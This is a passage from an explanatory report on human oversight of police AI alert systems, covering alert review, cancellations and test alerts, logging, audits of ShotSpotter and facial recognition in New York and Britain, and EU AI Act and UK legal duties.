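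Cities should not copy the industrial targets directly into a police contract, because the tasks differ. An industrial operator may have to diagnose a fault and adjust a plant, while a gunshot reviewer listens to a short clip and clicks a button. A city can estimate its own limit from the time a review takes. Suppose each review takes 45 seconds and a single reviewer handles alerts that arrive at random. At 40 alerts an hour, the reviewer is busy half of the time, and an alert waits 45 seconds on average before review begins. At 64 an hour, the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time and the average wait is three minutes, which is far too long if the alert is about a possible gun at a school door.

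The provider can set the threshold to fit such a limit, but it has to count alerts per hour, because a percentage can be misleading. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a driver-warning system that listens for hidden hazards. Limiting false alarms to 1 percent of the short stretches of sound it examined still produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving. That figure is approximate because it is based on six false alarms in about six minutes of safe driving.

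A limit must never delete the alerts that arrive after the tenth. If New Year's Eve brings 200 bangs an hour, the city needs more reviewers or a higher threshold that night. If it raises the threshold, someone has to accept that more shootings will be missed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied people who had too much to check and no instructions on where to look. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

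*High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase*, which reports four experiments, found that more eye-catching alerts can slow people's reactions. Making alerts more conspicuous may therefore be a poor response to overload.

### Expiry times and cancellations

People move, so an alert can be out of date by the time someone acts on it. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* makes a similar point about drivers, who may receive a warning so early that the danger has gone by the time they look for it. An alert should show the time of the last sighting and an expiry time, after which nobody may act on it without a new check. At Kenwood High School, the principal called the resource officer 13 minutes after the software issued its alert. A five-minute expiry would have prompted the principal to look for a newer picture or phone the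 safety office.

When an alert expires, the system should change its status to "no recent sighting" and notify any officers already on their way. The alert should stay visible, because the person may still be dangerous.

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and the system has to record whether it did. The simplest way is to change the original alert, so that anyone who opens it sees the word "cancelled" instead of the picture of a possible gun. Each recipient then presses a button to acknowledge the change, and a person phones or radios those who haven't. If each of 15 recipients, the number at Kenwood, has a 1 percent chance of missing the first notice, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one of them will miss it. Follow-up calls that reach 95 percent of those who missed it cut the chance that anyone is left uninformed to below 1 percent.

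The chain for cancelling an alert must include police radio as well as the provider's app. A dispatcher who has sent three cars should hear from all three that they have received the cancellation. Anyone who contacts the police about the same event through another channel needs to give the alert's number, or the dispatcher will treat an old alert as new information.

### Planted test alerts

Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, and at a school they may go years without seeing a real gun. Planted alerts address both problems. Airport X-ray machines already use them, occasionally inserting a fictional weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and then showing the screener whether they caught it.

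To test its reviewers, a weapon detection desk would mostly need pictures of real guns, because false alerts already occur in its normal work. A facial recognition team whose alerts are nearly always right needs false matches instead. Edakoth and colleagues' method could supply them, since it picks the highest-scoring pairs of different people between one threshold and the next stricter one. From the results, the deployer can learn how many errors each reviewer catches, which it can't learn from the daily rate of agreement with the software.

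Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that a reviewer is accurate. A reviewer who misses 1 gun in 10 still has about a 4 percent chance of passing all 30 tests in a set of 30 (0.9³⁰). Frequent tests also make guns more common on the screen than at the door, so reviewers may perform better during testing than afterwards. The safest arrangement is to keep planting test alerts at a low, steady rate. The software must intercept each one as soon as the reviewer approves it, because a planted alert that reached the police could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

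### Running the system without sending anyone

Before a city lets a system dispatch police, it can run the system in shadow mode, which records what the system would have done without letting it act. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) recommends shadow mode for automated traffic lights, power grids and buildings, to test the displays and notifications as well as the software. The paper also proposes that people outside the control room be able to pause the system. Engineers could pause it for four hours, a city official for 72 hours and a civic board for 30 days. Mushkani tested these overrides only in simulations, none of which involved police alerts.

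In the Copenhagen trial, researchers hid half of the alerts and found that dispatchers recognized nearly as many cardiac arrests without them. A police force could similarly record gunshot alerts without showing them to dispatchers, then compare them with emergency calls and hospital records. It could also count how many alerts each dispatcher would have received on a Saturday night.

One drawback of silent running is that the software may detect a shooting that nobody reports. The city should decide beforehand whether staff will watch the alerts live and, if so, when they must act on one. Because officers don't respond to silent alerts, the evidence they would have found at the scene is lost, and more alerts will remain unconfirmed. The city also cannot learn from the trial whether officers will grow tired of false alerts or draw their guns too quickly.

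### A weapon alert, field by field

Suppose a school's camera picks up a dark object in someone's hand. The first reviewer sees a clip without the software's score or a box around the object, and has 20 seconds to choose an answer.

| Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|
| "I can see a gun" | The dispatcher sends police at once, with the picture |
| "This is not a gun" | The system cancels the alert for everyone who can see it |
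| "I cannot tell" | A second reviewer, who does not see the first answer, has 20 seconds to judge |
| No answer in time | The alert goes to the second reviewer, marked "unchecked" |

Nobody outside the review team receives the alert before one of them has answered or both time limits have run out. That takes 40 seconds at most, during which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 56 metres, so the system should keep adding new sightings. If the second reviewer sees a gun or rules one out, the alert follows the first or second row of the table. If neither reviewer can tell, the dispatcher receives this:

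| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and status | Alert 412, version 3. Two reviewers could not identify the object |
| Time and place | First seen 19:04:10 at the north entrance. Last seen 19:04:40, walking towards the car park |
| Evidence | Eight-second clip, full picture and close-up |
| Seriousness if correct | Threat to life |
| Not known | Whether the object is a gun. Whether anyone is in danger. Where the person is now |
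| Earlier alerts here | 2 of the last 300 showed a gun |
| Valid until | 19:09:40, unless a camera or a person sees the object again |

The dispatcher reads out fixed wording: "Unconfirmed camera alert. A person near the north entrance is holding an object that nobody has identified. It could be a weapon. We have no report of shots or threats. Look at the picture before you approach." Police and the school agree in advance on what to send in this case, perhaps one car that stops at a distance while security staff search the live cameras. If two reviewers have failed to answer, the dispatcher must say that nobody has checked the picture.

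Suppose a guard then finds the person and sees that the object is an umbrella. The guard cancels the alert, and every recipient has 30 seconds to acknowledge the cancellation before the dispatcher calls them. Someone who still wants the police has to report a new sighting. The dispatcher sees that report next to the cancelled alert and the guard's reason for cancelling.

All of these times are starting points. If silent running shows that reviewers recognize phones and umbrellas within eight seconds, the school can shorten the first limit. If they keep running out of time, the school should check for poor pictures or too many simultaneous alerts before giving them longer.

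## Records of alerts, and what audits have found

The record of the school's alert 412 includes its number, its version and a list of people who acknowledged its cancellation. These entries help the dispatcher on the night, and months later they let somebody reconstruct what happened. An audit examines a system's records, performance or use against a stated standard, and auditors depend heavily on what others recorded at the time.

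### What to record for each alert

| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Input (the sound, picture or plate photograph) | Whether someone looking or listening afresh agrees with the alert |
| Score | Whether the alert was a borderline case |
| Threshold at that moment | Whether the system should have issued the alert at all |
| Software version | Whether errors became more common after an update |
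| Reviewer's decision and its time | How often reviewers overrule the software, and how quickly |
| Message sent, and to whom | What officers knew before they arrived |
| Action taken, with times | How long the response took, and whether officers stopped anyone |
| Outcome | How many alerts officers confirmed, disproved or could not settle |
| Later correction | Whether evidence found afterwards changed the outcome |

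To answer several of these questions, an auditor has to see two fields together. In the Michael Williams case in Chicago, an auditor who saw only the reviewer's final label would never learn that the software had classified the sound as a firecracker. Staff should therefore add corrections next to the original entry and never overwrite the original.

Alert records need a separate entry for the threshold because police can change it without anyone outside noticing. After the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the Police National Database's software, police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. Police leaders told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from forces, Biometric Update reported. A photograph that produced no suspect under the higher threshold could therefore have produced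 one a few weeks later, at the end of that month.

Even a log with all nine fields has a large gap, because it covers only cases in which the system issued an alert. An auditor can use it to calculate precision, but not the share of real events the system detected. The auditor can also work out the effect of a higher threshold by removing the alerts that would have fallen below it, but not the effect of a lower one, because the log omits events that scored too low for an alert. San José lacked the same information after its recalibration.

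A provider could fill part of this gap by keeping a random sample of the sounds its system rejects. Suppose the system discarded 50,000 sounds in a month, and staff listened to 500 of them and heard 3 gunshots. The best estimate would be 300 missed gunshots, but with so few in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 880. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the provider would have to store more street recordings.

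Keeping the input also affects the privacy of the people in it. On 17 November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers. Administrators can consult a log of every use and its result. The force's policy is to delete the photograph an officer takes within 31 days of the search, unless the force has a duty to disclose it, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. An auditor who arrives in the third month can count how often officers accepted a match in the first month, but cannot check those matches against the deleted photographs. The force could solve this by having someone check a random sample of searches every month, before the photographs are deleted.

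### New York's audit of its gunshot alerts

By June 2023, New York City had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter and had more than 2,000 sensors. Auditors for the city's Comptroller, its financial watchdog, then examined whether the police department was supervising the contract properly and published their findings in 2024.

The auditors first looked at July 2022, when the system performed worst by the contract's measure, and at September 2022. Police had confirmed 20 percent of alerts as shootings in July and 17 percent in September. Because these shares were so low, the auditors added January to June 2023, where the shares were even lower, from 8 to 13 percent. The most quoted figure, 13 percent, comes from June 2023 and is the top of that range.

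| Outcome of alerts in June 2023 | Number | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not included in the estimate |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |

Precision that month was between 13 and 95 percent, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. Brad Lander, then the comptroller, ignored this uncertainty when he later said that false positives sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His auditors had found evidence of such false positives for only 5 percent of alerts.

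Officers spent 426.9 hours at the scenes of unfounded and unconfirmed alerts in June, or about three and a half hours for every shooting they confirmed. That is almost 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert, and twice as many if two did. The auditors called this a potential waste of resources. The NYPD replied that it pays no overtime for these searches, because officers already on patrol carry them out. Even without overtime, the searches can delay the response to other calls, as the research in Chicago showed.

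The department could not have calculated the 426.9 hours without a lot of manual work, because its tracking sheet recorded when officers arrived but not when they finished. The auditors had to take each incident's closing time from a separate public dataset and match it to the tracking sheet by hand. Adding a field for closing time to the sheet would have made the calculation routine.

### How much faster the police arrived

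The auditors compared how quickly police responded to gunshot alerts and to emergency calls about shots fired outdoors. In June 2023, officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a call, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The difference was about five minutes in publicly available figures, but those included calls about every "critical" incident, including robberies and burglaries.

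The NYPD objected that response times measured from a call leave out the time people hesitate before dialing. This is a good objection, but response times measured from an alert also leave out the time ShotSpotter took to send it, which averaged 43 seconds. Officers responding to alerts therefore arrived about 4 minutes 33 seconds after the shot. The alert's advantage is greater than the auditors' figure only if callers take longer than 43 seconds to get through, which they probably do. In Piza's Kansas City data, the first call came 93 seconds after the alert. With the same delay in New York, the advantage would be about 3 minutes 11 seconds, roughly twice the auditors' figure but still well short of five minutes.

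Some of the audit's findings also favour the system. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, so without the system the police might never have known about them. The auditors found that the sensors were generally in places with many shootings, as the NYPD had claimed, although five precincts with high numbers were left out at first.

The police department objected mainly to using confirmed shootings as the measure of performance. Officers assign the outcome after a first look at the scene, and a cartridge case or a witness may turn up later. The auditors agreed that later evidence should count but pointed out that the department did not track it, so nobody could say how many outcomes it would change. The definition of a confirmed shooting is also generous in one respect, because a 911 call reporting a shooting is enough to confirm an alert even if officers find nothing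 at the scene.

### How false alerts help to meet the contract's target

The contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the coverage areas, leaving out silenced weapons and the smallest calibres, and to locate it within 25 metres. The NYPD and the company calculated performance as

performance = A / (A + M + R)

where A is the number of alerts sent to the police, M the number of shootings the system missed, and R the number that the software or a reviewer wrongly rejected. The problem is that A includes every alert, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. To reach 90 percent, A has to be at least nine times M + R, so nine alerts about fireworks offset one missed shooting.

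In Manhattan in July 2022, the company sent 95 alerts, missed 7 shootings and wrongly rejected 11. It scored 95 out of 113, or 84 percent, which was below the target. If it had sent another 67 alerts, all false, it would have scored 162 out of 180, or 90 percent, and met the target.

The audit contains no evidence that the company padded its alerts in this way. The company's reviewers dismiss most of the sounds they receive, and it missed the Manhattan target in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. By the first half of 2023, it scored above 90 percent in every borough. But the police could not tell from this formula how much of an improvement came from catching more shootings and how much from sending more alerts.

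Counting only confirmed shootings gives a very different result. If 20 percent of Manhattan's 95 alerts in July 2022 were confirmed shootings, the same share as in the whole city, the system detected about 19. The company missed or rejected another 18, so the system detected about half of the total of 37. This estimate is rough, because Manhattan's share may have differed and some unconfirmed alerts were surely gunfire. It also leaves out any missed shooting that no caller or patrol reported. But it applies a similar standard of evidence to the shootings the system caught and those it missed.

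The financial penalties also gave the company a reason to send doubtful alerts. If it missed its target in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owed the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but it owed nothing for a false alert. The auditors recommended a standard that takes account of unconfirmed alerts, and the NYPD reasonably objected that nobody had proposed one. A reasonable start would be to measure the share of confirmed shootings that produced an alert and the share of alerts that officers confirmed, updating both as later evidence arrives.

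### What happened to the contract

The auditors advised the NYPD not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The department refused, saying that losing the service might endanger the public. It accepted two of the audit's five recommendations, agreeing to hold the company to the existing 90 percent target and to pay its bills on time, but neither change would address false alerts.

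In February 2025 the New York City comptroller refused, on procedural grounds, to register a renewal of the ShotSpotter contract that was to run until December 2027. According to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the new agreement added an optional year that the original terms did not allow, and the NYPD had signed it without the required legal approvals. The comptroller's office said the audit had played no part in the decision, because the office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds. The release also reported 7,262 alerts without a confirmed shooting in six months. At June's average of about 31 minutes each, those searches would have taken about 3,800 hours.

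The refusal sent the contract back to the NYPD to reconsider but did not end the use of gunshot alerts in New York. The department's 2026 policy still sets out how staff handle them.

### Facial recognition searches without a recorded review

New York also has an annual audit of police surveillance technology, which an inspector general for the NYPD carries out under a city law called the POST Act. In November 2026 the inspector general's office reported on facial recognition, which one NYPD section had used for about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

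Department policy requires a colleague to check each candidate face and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives it. But about 33 percent of the searches that the Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. This figure may overstate the problem, because the written rules were ambiguous and a search that finds nobody may leave a supervisor with nothing to approve. Some units also failed to record the colleagues' checks, so the auditors could not easily tell whether the colleagues had skipped the checks or done them without recording them.

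From October 2023 to October 2025, the NYPD approved 98 requests for US Customs and Border Protection to search images outside the department's own collections. The records contain no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. Every request may have been justified, but an auditor could not tell from these records whether supervisors considered each request carefully or simply approved them all.

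Some searches are never recorded in the log. The audit followed a complaint by the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, alleging that police were avoiding their own restrictions by asking other agencies for help. In one case, an NYPD investigator had a Fire Department official look for a protester with Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service. A judge later found that this clearly broke police policy. The NYPD's own search records would not have revealed the search. The inspector general made 17 recommendations, including auditable records for searches through outside agencies. The NYPD said it had since moved its Intelligence Division's requests into a central case system.

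### The British inspection of database searches

Britain's home secretary asked for a similar examination in November 2025, after testing revealed the bias in the national database's software. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, carried out the work. In March and April 2026 its inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces: the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. They published their report in November 2026.

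The inspectors found that some investigators mistook matches for evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", LBC reported. Experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs corroboration, but less experienced ones, who were more likely to request a search, understood this less well.

Police make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but forces often lacked the records to tell whether the searches helped to solve crimes. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each, while several made fewer than 1,000. The inspectors also could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch went further, saying that police were not even logging their use of the technology. The criticism that Biometric Update reported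 was narrower, since a force may log every search and still be unable to count how many led to an arrest.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches of two national databases, or about 2 percent. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the people in the other 3,925 searches were in either database.

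HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarizes its 16 recommendations, which include national standards, clearer supervision and better training for investigators. Some have deadlines. For example, officials should review the audit rules by 30 June 2027, and police leaders should decide by the end of 2027 what data every force must collect.

The audit rules are modest. Each force is supposed to have an auditor examine 1 percent of its facial recognition search records, but figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council show that few forces did.

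| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1 percent | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces met the audit requirement. Two audited exactly the required number, and ten audited more.

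### What a 1 percent sample can detect

Even a force that follows the rule may learn very little from it. If a share f of all searches has some fault, such as a missing reason for the search, and an auditor checks n files at random, then

probability of seeing no fault = (1 − f)ⁿ

A force with 1,000 searches a year has to check 10 files. If 50 of its searches (5 percent) are faulty, there is a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that the auditor will find no faulty searches among those 10. A force with 25,000 searches has to check 250 files, so at the same fault rate it is almost certain to find at least one.

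| Share of searches with the fault | Chance of missing it with 10 files | Chance of missing it with 250 files |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 78% |

The number of files an auditor checks matters far more than the percentage of searches they represent. An auditor needs 59 files to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5 percent of searches, whether the force made 1,000 searches or 25,000. For a fault that affects 1 percent of searches, the auditor needs 299. A minimum number of files per force would therefore be a better rule than the current flat percentage. If a small force finds nothing wrong in 10 files, as many as a quarter of its searches could still be faulty.

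All this assumes that the auditor recognizes every fault, and a wrong match between two similar faces is harder to spot than an empty box on a form. If the auditor notices only half of the faults, the chance of a clean report from 10 files rises from 60 to 78 percent. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare but serious harm. Forces could add every search that led to an arrest to the random sample, since a wrong match in those cases may have put someone in a cell overnight.

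### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has been auditing police use of facial recognition one force at a time. It began with South Wales and Gwent, and published a summary of that audit in August (ICO, 2025). The findings gave "a high level of assurance" about the two forces' processes and procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* noted that the ICO had agreed the scope of the audit with the forces.

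Audits of this kind cover how a force handles personal data, including whether it has a lawful basis for using people's images, trains its staff and deletes pictures on time. A force could do all of this well and still stop the wrong people if its software or officers were poor at comparing faces.

Audits of the Essex and Leicestershire forces followed. Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition before its audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The audit therefore did not cause the pause, but an audit can check whether a force has dealt with such problems before it resumes using the technology. In Leicestershire the auditors examined only database searches, because the force was not using live facial recognition.

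By August 2026 the ICO had also audited the West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester forces, and had made 107 recommendations in five audits. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reported that forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching databases. Forces had generally taken care not to collect more data than they needed for live deployments. But several needed clearer records of where their images came from and whom they shared them with, and better checks on accuracy and bias.

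The Metropolitan Police audit, published in November 2026, had a similar result. The ICO made 11 recommendations about live facial recognition and 18 about database searches, Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reported. The ICO marked three recommendations urgent, all about searches. The force's data protection officer, who is supposed to advise on such systems, seemed "detached from the oversight and management" of them.

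Some of the Met's gaps were in its records. Staff said they searched the national database only when the force's own system found no match, but the force had not properly documented this procedure. It also did not officially record who had completed training in live facial recognition. The auditors could not confirm that investigators were deleting pictures on time after searching with them. Both uses still received a "reasonable" rating, meaning procedures existed but needed improvement.

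Live cameras get most public attention, which may partly explain why their records are better than those of image searches. The Met publishes a row of data for every live deployment, which outsiders can check for mistakes. Police run image searches in an office, and the person in the picture may never learn about the search unless an officer visits them.

### Who audits, and what the police must do about it

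These auditors differ in how close they can get to the records and in what they can do if the police disagree.

| Auditor | Access | Power over the police |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Comptroller | Police tracking data and the company's performance reports, but no sensor locations | Recommendations. Can reject a contract only on procedure |
| New York's police inspector general | Search logs and approvals | Recommendations |
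| HMICFRS | Visits to seven forces and the National Crime Agency | Recommendations with deadlines |
| A British force's own auditor | 1 percent of search records, and in two forces no access to the database | Depends on the force's managers |
| ICO | Policies, records and staff, within a scope agreed with the force | Recommendations, with separate powers to enforce data protection law |

Most of these findings are not binding. The NYPD rejected the comptroller's main recommendation, and Chicago's police went years without carrying out some of the corrective actions their inspector general recommended. Publicity or a council's control of the budget can still lead police to act on recommendations, but a force that is willing to wait can often avoid doing so.

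The ICO is in a stronger position because it can issue enforcement notices. It issued one to the Met over data protection failures in August 2026, before the facial recognition audit. The audits were voluntary, which may partly explain why the forces cooperated and were ready to accept recommendations. The ICO has so far relied on talks with the Home Office and police leaders to address the bias in the national database, but it has reserved the right to take further action.

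The British government now plans an independent body with the power to pause deployments of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Most of the auditors in the table have weaker powers. To use its power well, the body would need to know what each deployment achieved and whom it harmed, but the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that follow live facial recognition.

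## Legal duties of human oversight, logging and audit

A police force can usually ignore an auditor's recommendations without breaking the law. It may break the law if it scans faces in the European Union without a judge's approval, or uses facial recognition in Britain without checking it for racial bias. Most of the specific rules cover facial recognition, and far fewer cover alerts about gunshots, weapons or number plates.

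### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that deploy them. It bans a few uses and imposes duties on them for systems it classes as high-risk, including those listed in its Annex III, such as facial recognition at a distance.

| Article | Who is bound | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Police using live facial recognition in public places | Use it only for listed purposes, with approval for each use | 2 February 2025 |
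| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign trained overseers with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |

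The articles in the last four rows were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A summary of the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to the wording of these four articles.

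The duties will apply to a system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This grace period applies to a type and model rather than to each unit, so a police force could install new units of an old model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to meet the oversight rules.

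National market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk duties. For police facial recognition, the enforcer is normally the data protection authority. Companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to allow fines against public bodies such as police forces.

Article 4 applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. A police force that uses a gunshot detector must therefore take some steps to train its staff, but a short course might be enough.

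### Live facial recognition under Article 5

Police in the EU may use live facial recognition in public places only if national law allows it and it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. The third is to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

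A court or an independent authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the request is rejected. They also have to report each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. No decision that harms someone's legal position may rest solely on the system's output.

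London's deployments would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Article 5 allows the technology to be used only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people, whereas the Met compares passers-by on an ordinary shopping street with a watchlist of thousands.

The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Under Article 26, police looking for a particular suspect need approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval to first identify a suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. That exception probably covers the most common kind of search, in which an investigator has a picture of an unknown thief and wants to identify them.

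### What police must log in the EU

For facial recognition at a distance, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the start and end of each period of use, the database searched, the images that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

This list is shorter than the nine fields an auditor would want for each alert. It includes the image and the reviewer's name, but not the score, the threshold or the outcome. An auditor using only these entries could find out who approved a match, but not whether officers stopped the right person. Article 12 also has a general requirement to record events that help identify risks, so a provider may well log more. A deployer that wants the other fields would do better to write them into the contract than to rely on this requirement.

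European police already have a separate logging duty under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. Their systems must record when and why someone consulted or disclosed personal data and, as far as possible, who that person was.

### Two people for each match

Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification made by facial recognition at a distance until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act's explanatory text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that an automatic log entry may be enough to record their checks.

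Neither text makes clear whether the second reviewer may know the first reviewer's answer, although a second reviewer who just follows the first adds no protection. A deployer could formally comply by having two people each click quickly to confirm on the same screen.

The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police therefore need two people to check each match unless such a law exempts them. But a government that finds this check inconvenient can legislate to remove it for the police, who are the most important users of this technology in public places.

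There is a reasonable case for an exception for live deployments, where the person may be gone before a second officer checks the match. The case is much weaker for database searches, since an investigator with week-old footage can usually wait for a colleague.

### Whether a gunshot alert is high-risk

*Law Enforcement*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the AI Act, says that the policing entry in Annex III does not cover gunshot detectors, because they respond to sounds and not to people. The page also excludes weapon detectors, systems that look for running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone, and number-plate readers that look for particular vehicles. It notes that plate data can later create privacy risks, for instance by showing where someone has travelled. Software that picks out likely smugglers from their routes, as the US Border Patrol's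 does, might count as profiling, which is on the Annex III list.

A gunshot detector could still be high-risk under point 5(d), which concerns emergency services. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, that entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls from people and systems "to be used to dispatch" emergency services, including the police, or to prioritise their dispatch. A gunshot detector does not evaluate calls from people, so whether the entry covers it depends on whether its alerts are used for dispatch.

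Among the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the closest to a gunshot detector is a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and either triggers the dispatch of firefighters or clearly recommends where to send them. The Commission considers this system high-risk even though it supports staff decisions rather than replacing them. By that reasoning, a gunshot detector is not exempt from the high-risk category just because a dispatcher or reviewer is involved. In Chicago, police had to answer every alert as urgently as the most serious emergency calls, so an alert in effect determined that a car would be sent.

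A gunshot detector seems closer to the wildfire system than to another of the Commission's examples, systems that analyse data for early signs of a disaster before anyone calls the emergency services. Those systems are not high-risk under this entry, and a provider could point out that a gunshot detector also picks up an event before anyone calls. But a gunshot alert gives the police a location to drive to, while a flood forecast leaves someone else to decide whether and where to send a crew.

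Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose for which the provider sells it. A gunshot detector marketed to get officers to shootings faster is probably high-risk. The same microphones might not be if the company sold them only to help investigators reconstruct a shooting afterwards. A camera that sends weapon alerts only to a school's own guards is also harder to classify, because guards are not an emergency service.

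A provider can also decide for itself that a listed system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must document that assessment, and the authorities can ask to see it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on the dispatch entry, but even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

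The classification is clearer for systems that analyse emergency calls. Under the Commission's classification, an assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even if the call-taker makes the decision. The software tested in Copenhagen listened for signs of cardiac arrest. A program that only transcribes a poor-quality call is not high-risk.

### The United Kingdom

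No single law governs British police use of facial recognition. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, police rely on common law powers and several general statutes for live deployments, including the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. The Information Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission are the regulators, and anyone who thinks the police have broken the law can go to court.

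Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court after the force used live facial recognition near him while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal decided in his favour on three of his five grounds. It held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. It also held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, which the equality duty on public bodies required it to do.

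Under the judgment, police could continue using live facial recognition if they had clearer rules and made proper enquiries about bias. The court found that the technology's effect on Bridges himself was proportionate.

South Wales Police had also argued that a person always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court agreed that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not satisfy the equality duty, noting that people also make mistakes when identifying others. The supplier had refused to reveal its training data on grounds of commercial secrecy, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from satisfying itself about bias in some other way. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test is the kind of enquiry that the duty calls for.

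Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police systems had to log the time of each consultation or disclosure of personal data, the reason for it, and where possible the person responsible. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement to log the reason. The government expected this to save about 1.5 million hours of police time a year and argued that an officer misusing a database was unlikely to record the real reason.

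A dishonest officer can record a false reason for a search, but most of the problems that auditors have found involved carelessness or confusion. An officer who searches for a face without understanding what a match proves has no reason to lie about the purpose. If no reason is recorded, an auditor can learn that the search took place but has to ask the officer whether it was justified. Where the law does not require a recorded reason, a force can require one under its own policy.

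The 2025 Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. If an officer approved every match without looking, the decisions would therefore still count as solely automated, although it would be difficult to prove what the officer had looked at.

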